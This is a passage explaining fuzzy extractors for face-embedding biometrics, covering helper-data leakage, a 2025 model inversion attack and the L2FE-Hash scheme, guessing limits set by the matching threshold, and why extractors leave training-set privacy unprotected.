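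The helper data also reveals information about the embedding. Anyone who sees 001 knows that the embedding is either 110 or 001, which leaves one bit of uncertainty instead of three. The security proof therefore requires embeddings that are hard to guess even for someone who has the helper data.

Face embeddings may not meet this requirement. *Model Inversion Attacks Meet Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) introduces an attack, PIPE, that succeeded more than 89% of the time in most tests against earlier schemes. It also proposes an extractor, L2FE-Hash, for embeddings compared by Euclidean distance. L2FE-Hash's guarantee is computational, meaning it assumes that no feasible computer can solve a certain problem. The guarantee is meant to hold even if the attacker steals everything the server stores.

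No extractor can make a face harder to guess than the matching rule allows. If the system accepts one stranger in 10,000, a thief with the database can run public faces through the network until one reproduces the key, which takes about 10,000 attempts on average. The key is therefore about as hard to guess as a 13-bit secret. In the three-bit scheme, a successful match also recovers the original embedding, which the thief can then give to a decoder.

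A fuzzy extractor doesn't protect a classifier's training set either. It replaces a stored embedding with data that is useful only to someone who has a similar face. A classifier's weights, however, must work on every photo, and anyone who has them can compute scores and gradients. The people whose photos were used to train the embedding network still need separate protection. If that network was trained only on public photos, the remaining risk to employee 12 comes from the stored data and the matching service.
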